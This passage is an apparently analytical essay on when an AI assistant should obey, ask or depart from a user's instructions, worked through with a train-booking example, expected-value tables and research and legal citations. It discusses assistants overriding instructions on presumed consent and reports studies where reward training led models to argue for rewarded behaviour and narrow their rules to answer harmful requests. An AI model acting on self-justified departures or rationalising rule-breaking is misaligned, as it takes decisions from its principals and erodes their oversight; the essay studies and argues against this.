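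Later experiments confirm that an assistant needs a good model of the person it helps. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people were still learning which of several options gave the best reward. A robot that ignored this learning left them worse off than no robot at all in almost every case. By contrast, *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports an assistant that helped people build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told what they were building. People rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But an assistant can infer much more about a finished house from a half-built one than about the reasons for a trip from a request for a train ticket.

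An agent that starts out too sure of the wrong goal can also be hard to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot is more than two-thirds sure that she wants one at the side and one on top. She gets the wrong structure wherever she puts her block. If she puts it at the side, the robot puts its block on top, because her move fits both plans. If she puts it on top, the robot puts its block at the side.

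They solve this with a robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal. It infers that someone who wanted a block on top would have put one there herself, so a block at the side means she wants both blocks at the side. This works only in games where the human can signal each goal without losing anything. Mara could send a similar signal by saying "Tuesday, even if the meeting moves", but she would have to suspect that the assistant might otherwise change her ticket.

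### When each knows something the other doesn't

Even a perfectly rational principal may lack information that her agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

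Code that matches the user's system scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5. If the assistant always waits for approval without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to approve whenever she has the new system, for an average score of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and waits for approval only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75, so always deferring to her isn't the best policy.

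But the assistant could also tell her which code it has. She would then approve only when the code matched her system, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without any loss. Mara's assistant can forward the organiser's email, but Mara would find it harder to pass on everything relevant that she knows, since she doesn't know what the assistant has overlooked.

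### Obey, ask or depart

Garber and colleagues assume that getting approval has no downside, but in practice it takes up the principal's time. Let *p* be the probability that she would approve of a departure, *G* the gain if she would, *L* the loss if she wouldn't, and *c* the value of the time she would spend on the question. *G* and *L* are measured relative to obeying, which scores 0.

Departing yields *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking yields *pG* − *c*, because the agent departs if she says yes and obeys if she says no.

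Suppose the assistant is 80 per cent sure that Mara would approve of the Thursday ticket. She gains 100 from the ticket if she would approve and loses 300 if she wouldn't, and the trouble of reading a message counts as a loss of 5. Departing has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, while asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75. Asking is better because it avoids the 20 per cent risk of losing 300, an expected loss of 60, and takes only 5 to do so.

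| Probability she would approve | Obey | Ask | Depart | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | −2 | −288 | obey |
| 50% | 0 | 45 | −100 | ask |
| 80% | 0 | 75 | 20 | ask |
| 99% | 0 | 94 | 96 | depart |

With these numbers, asking is best whenever *p* is between 5 per cent and about 98 per cent. If the assistant can't ask, it should depart from the instruction only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*), or 75 per cent. It should therefore buy the Thursday ticket if *p* is 80 per cent, but book Tuesday as instructed if *p* is 70 per cent.

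Mara is in interviews, so she may not reply in time. Suppose the chance that she does is only one in four, and the assistant will buy the Thursday ticket if it hears nothing. Asking then yields 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 − 5 = 30, which is still better than buying the ticket straight away. She might also suggest something the assistant hadn't considered, such as buying both tickets, and the formula leaves out that possible benefit of asking.

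Designers have used this kind of calculation for decades. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment. The thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should be surer before opening one. But LookOut offered unrequested help rather than replacing anything the user had asked for, and a wrong guess left only a draft she could delete.

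Two groups have recently adapted the method to language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weighed the expected benefit of asking the user a question against the user's effort in answering it, across four kinds of task, including booking flights. Their method matched or beat the best fixed confidence thresholds they had tuned by hand for each task.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a program that lists what a user might mean, simulates her possible answers to a question, and asks only if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify asking. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A system trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The new program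 also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked.

When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the program often found no benefit in asking first. The same is true for Mara if she can get a refund and a wrong Thursday ticket costs her only 10, because departing then yields 80 − 2 = 78, slightly more than asking. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this adjustment well, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. However, the simulated users had made ambiguous requests rather than given clear instructions that later became outdated.

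### Why agents overestimate approval

The case for departing depends heavily on *p*, which an agent can easily overestimate by forgetting that most instructions are sound. Suppose 5 per cent of Mara's instructions are mistaken, meaning that she would want something else if she knew what the assistant knows. The assistant's detector flags 80 per cent of the mistaken instructions and passes 80 per cent of the sound ones.

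Out of 1,000 instructions, 50 are mistaken, and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 40 of its 230 flags, about 17 per cent, are correct. An assistant that knows its detector is "80 per cent accurate" might take *p* to be 0.8 and depart from a flagged instruction. But *p* is actually about 0.17, and Mara would lose an average of about 230 points each time the assistant departed.

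The detector's false alarms matter most because there are so many sound instructions. If it passes 99 per cent of them, it raises 9.5 false alarms per 1,000 instructions on average, and about 81 per cent of its alarms are right. It has to pass at least 98.6 per cent of sound instructions for 75 per cent of its alarms to be right, the level that justifies departing when the assistant can't ask.

Even when the agent correctly detects that something is wrong with an instruction, it still has to choose the right replacement. If it does so four times out of five, the chance that Mara would approve of what it does with the better detector falls from 81 to about 65 per cent, which is below the threshold again. In her case, for example, the assistant is right that the Tuesday booking needs changing but wrong that Thursday alone should replace it.

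Nobody knows the real percentages for assistants like Mara's, and they will vary with the evidence. An email from the organiser is much stronger evidence of a mistake than a general impression that Mara rarely travels on Tuesdays.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts a correct guess as a pure gain. But if Mara's sovereignty covers her own travel, the assistant wrongs her by deciding for her, even when it chooses the ticket she would have chosen. One could count this wrong as a loss, *W*, whenever the agent departs without permission. If *W* is 30, departing when 80 per cent sure yields −10 instead of 20, and an agent that can't ask needs to be 82.5 per cent sure. However, this implies that a large enough gain could always outweigh her claim to decide. Someone who regards that claim as a right would object to putting a number on it at all.

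The principal also can't check the agent's claim that she would have agreed. Mara can find out whether a train ran or a meeting moved, but not what she would have said if asked. If she objects to the Thursday ticket, the assistant can reply that she would have agreed at three o'clock, before she was tired and annoyed. If she likes the ticket, that doesn't prove she would have agreed beforehand.

This makes hypothetical consent a convenient excuse for an agent that wants to depart for its own reasons. English law does not accept the excuse from fiduciaries, people such as company directors and trustees who owe someone else a duty of loyalty. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), men who worked for a business that recovered lost assets had taken for themselves an opportunity to do this work for a dead Georgian billionaire's family. The UK Supreme Court required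 them to hand over the profits, less an allowance for their work, and refused to let fiduciaries argue that they could have made the same profits honestly.

*Accounting for Profits* (2025), a case note in the Cambridge Law Journal, explains that a fiduciary's liability to account for profits is the same even if the principal would have consented. Fiduciaries often know more than their principals, and a strict rule encourages them to disclose what they know and get actual consent. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the case (2025), Lord Leggatt said that only actual consent, not hypothetical consent, makes it lawful for a fiduciary to use a principal's property, information or opportunities for personal benefit or any unauthorised purpose.

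Mara's assistant has less reason to deceive itself, since it doesn't profit from sending her on Thursday. But a company could earn commission on the tickets its agent sells, and developers may reward an agent in training for finishing tasks quickly. Either incentive could bias the agent toward concluding that its user would approve.

There is some evidence that training can bias a model's reasoning towards the behaviour it rewards. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models whose training rewarded behaviour that conflicted with their written instructions. The models increasingly argued for the rewarded behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers took models trained to follow certain rules and rewarded them for answering harmful requests. In their reasoning, the models came to interpret the rules more narrowly, so that the rules no longer covered the requests.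 Neither experiment tested claims about what a user would have wanted. Such claims seem at least as easy to distort, because an unspoken wish, unlike a rule, has no fixed wording.

### Notice, reversible steps and recorded reasons

A defender of departures can answer these objections with safeguards. The first is to notify the person who gave the instructions, as German law normally requires before an agent departs from them. Once Mara has replied, nobody has to infer what she would have said.

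A second safeguard is to choose steps that Mara can reverse. The assistant could hold seats on both days if the railway allows it, which would protect her from rising fares while leaving the choice to her. Horvitz recommends "doing less" when a program is uncertain. For example, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) goes further and proposes assistants that increase a person's ability to influence what happens, without trying to work out her goals. Holding both seats would give Mara more influence over her trip even if the assistant never learns about her sister.

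But a reversible step can become permanent if nobody notices it. A refundable ticket doesn't help Mara if she finds it after the refund deadline. Her calendar shows the new train, so by then she may also have told her sister that she isn't coming on Tuesday.

The third safeguard is to record the reason before acting. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should always give reasons for refusing a command, and that the user should often be able to overrule it. They would let her overrule a refusal meant to protect her or to prevent something unethical or illegal, if she accepts responsibility for the result, but not a refusal that protects other people nearby. Their proposal works best for refusals, because the machine hasn't yet done anything the user can't reverse, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

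A recorded reason can't prove that Mara would have agreed, and a biased agent can write a persuasive one. The record is more useful if it includes things she can check, such as what the agent knew, how sure it was and why it couldn't ask. The agent could also record a prediction each time it asks, before it sees her answer. If it predicts approval with 90 per cent confidence in 100 cases and she approves in only 60, she knows that its estimates are too high. Accurate predictions would be reassuring, but they would come from times when she was available, and she may want different things when nobody can reach her.

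### The cost of asking too often

The same figures show why an agent isn't safest asking about everything, even though asking is much better than guessing. The table gives the total score for 1,000 instructions, of which 50 are mistaken. It assumes that the agent always chooses the right replacement for a mistaken instruction and that Mara always answers correctly.

| Policy | Detector passes 80% of sound instructions | Detector passes 99% of sound instructions |
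|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 0 | 0 |
| Depart at every alarm | −53,000 | 1,150 |
| Ask at every alarm | 2,850 | about 3,750 |
| Ask about every instruction | 0 | 0 |

Asking about every instruction gains 5,000 points by correcting all 50 mistakes, but the 1,000 questions lose the same amount. Asking only when the detector raises an alarm does much better, even with the poor detector, where five out of six questions are unnecessary. If Mara gets so many questions that each one subtracts 20 points instead of 5, asking at every alarm from the poor detector loses 600 points overall. Doing the same with the better detector still gains about 3,000.

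The burden of a question also depends on when it comes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey, which found that the timing of an interruption affected how well people did a task. It also cites 2008 work by Mark and colleagues on the effort people need to recover from a badly timed interruption. If a message to Mara at lunch is a burden of 5, the same message in the middle of an interview might be a burden of 40. Even then, at 80 per cent confidence, it would be worth sending, since asking is better than departing until the burden reaches 60.

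Too many questions can also make the answers worse. If Mara habitually approves requests without reading them, asking her no longer protects her from a wrong guess. The assistant buys the Thursday ticket whether or not she would want it, so asking yields 20 − 5 = 15, which is less than departing without asking. Its record of her consent also means very little.

Mara can reduce questions by giving the assistant standing permission for routine changes. The assistant can also ask less urgent questions together after her interviews, as long as nothing will sell out in the meantime.
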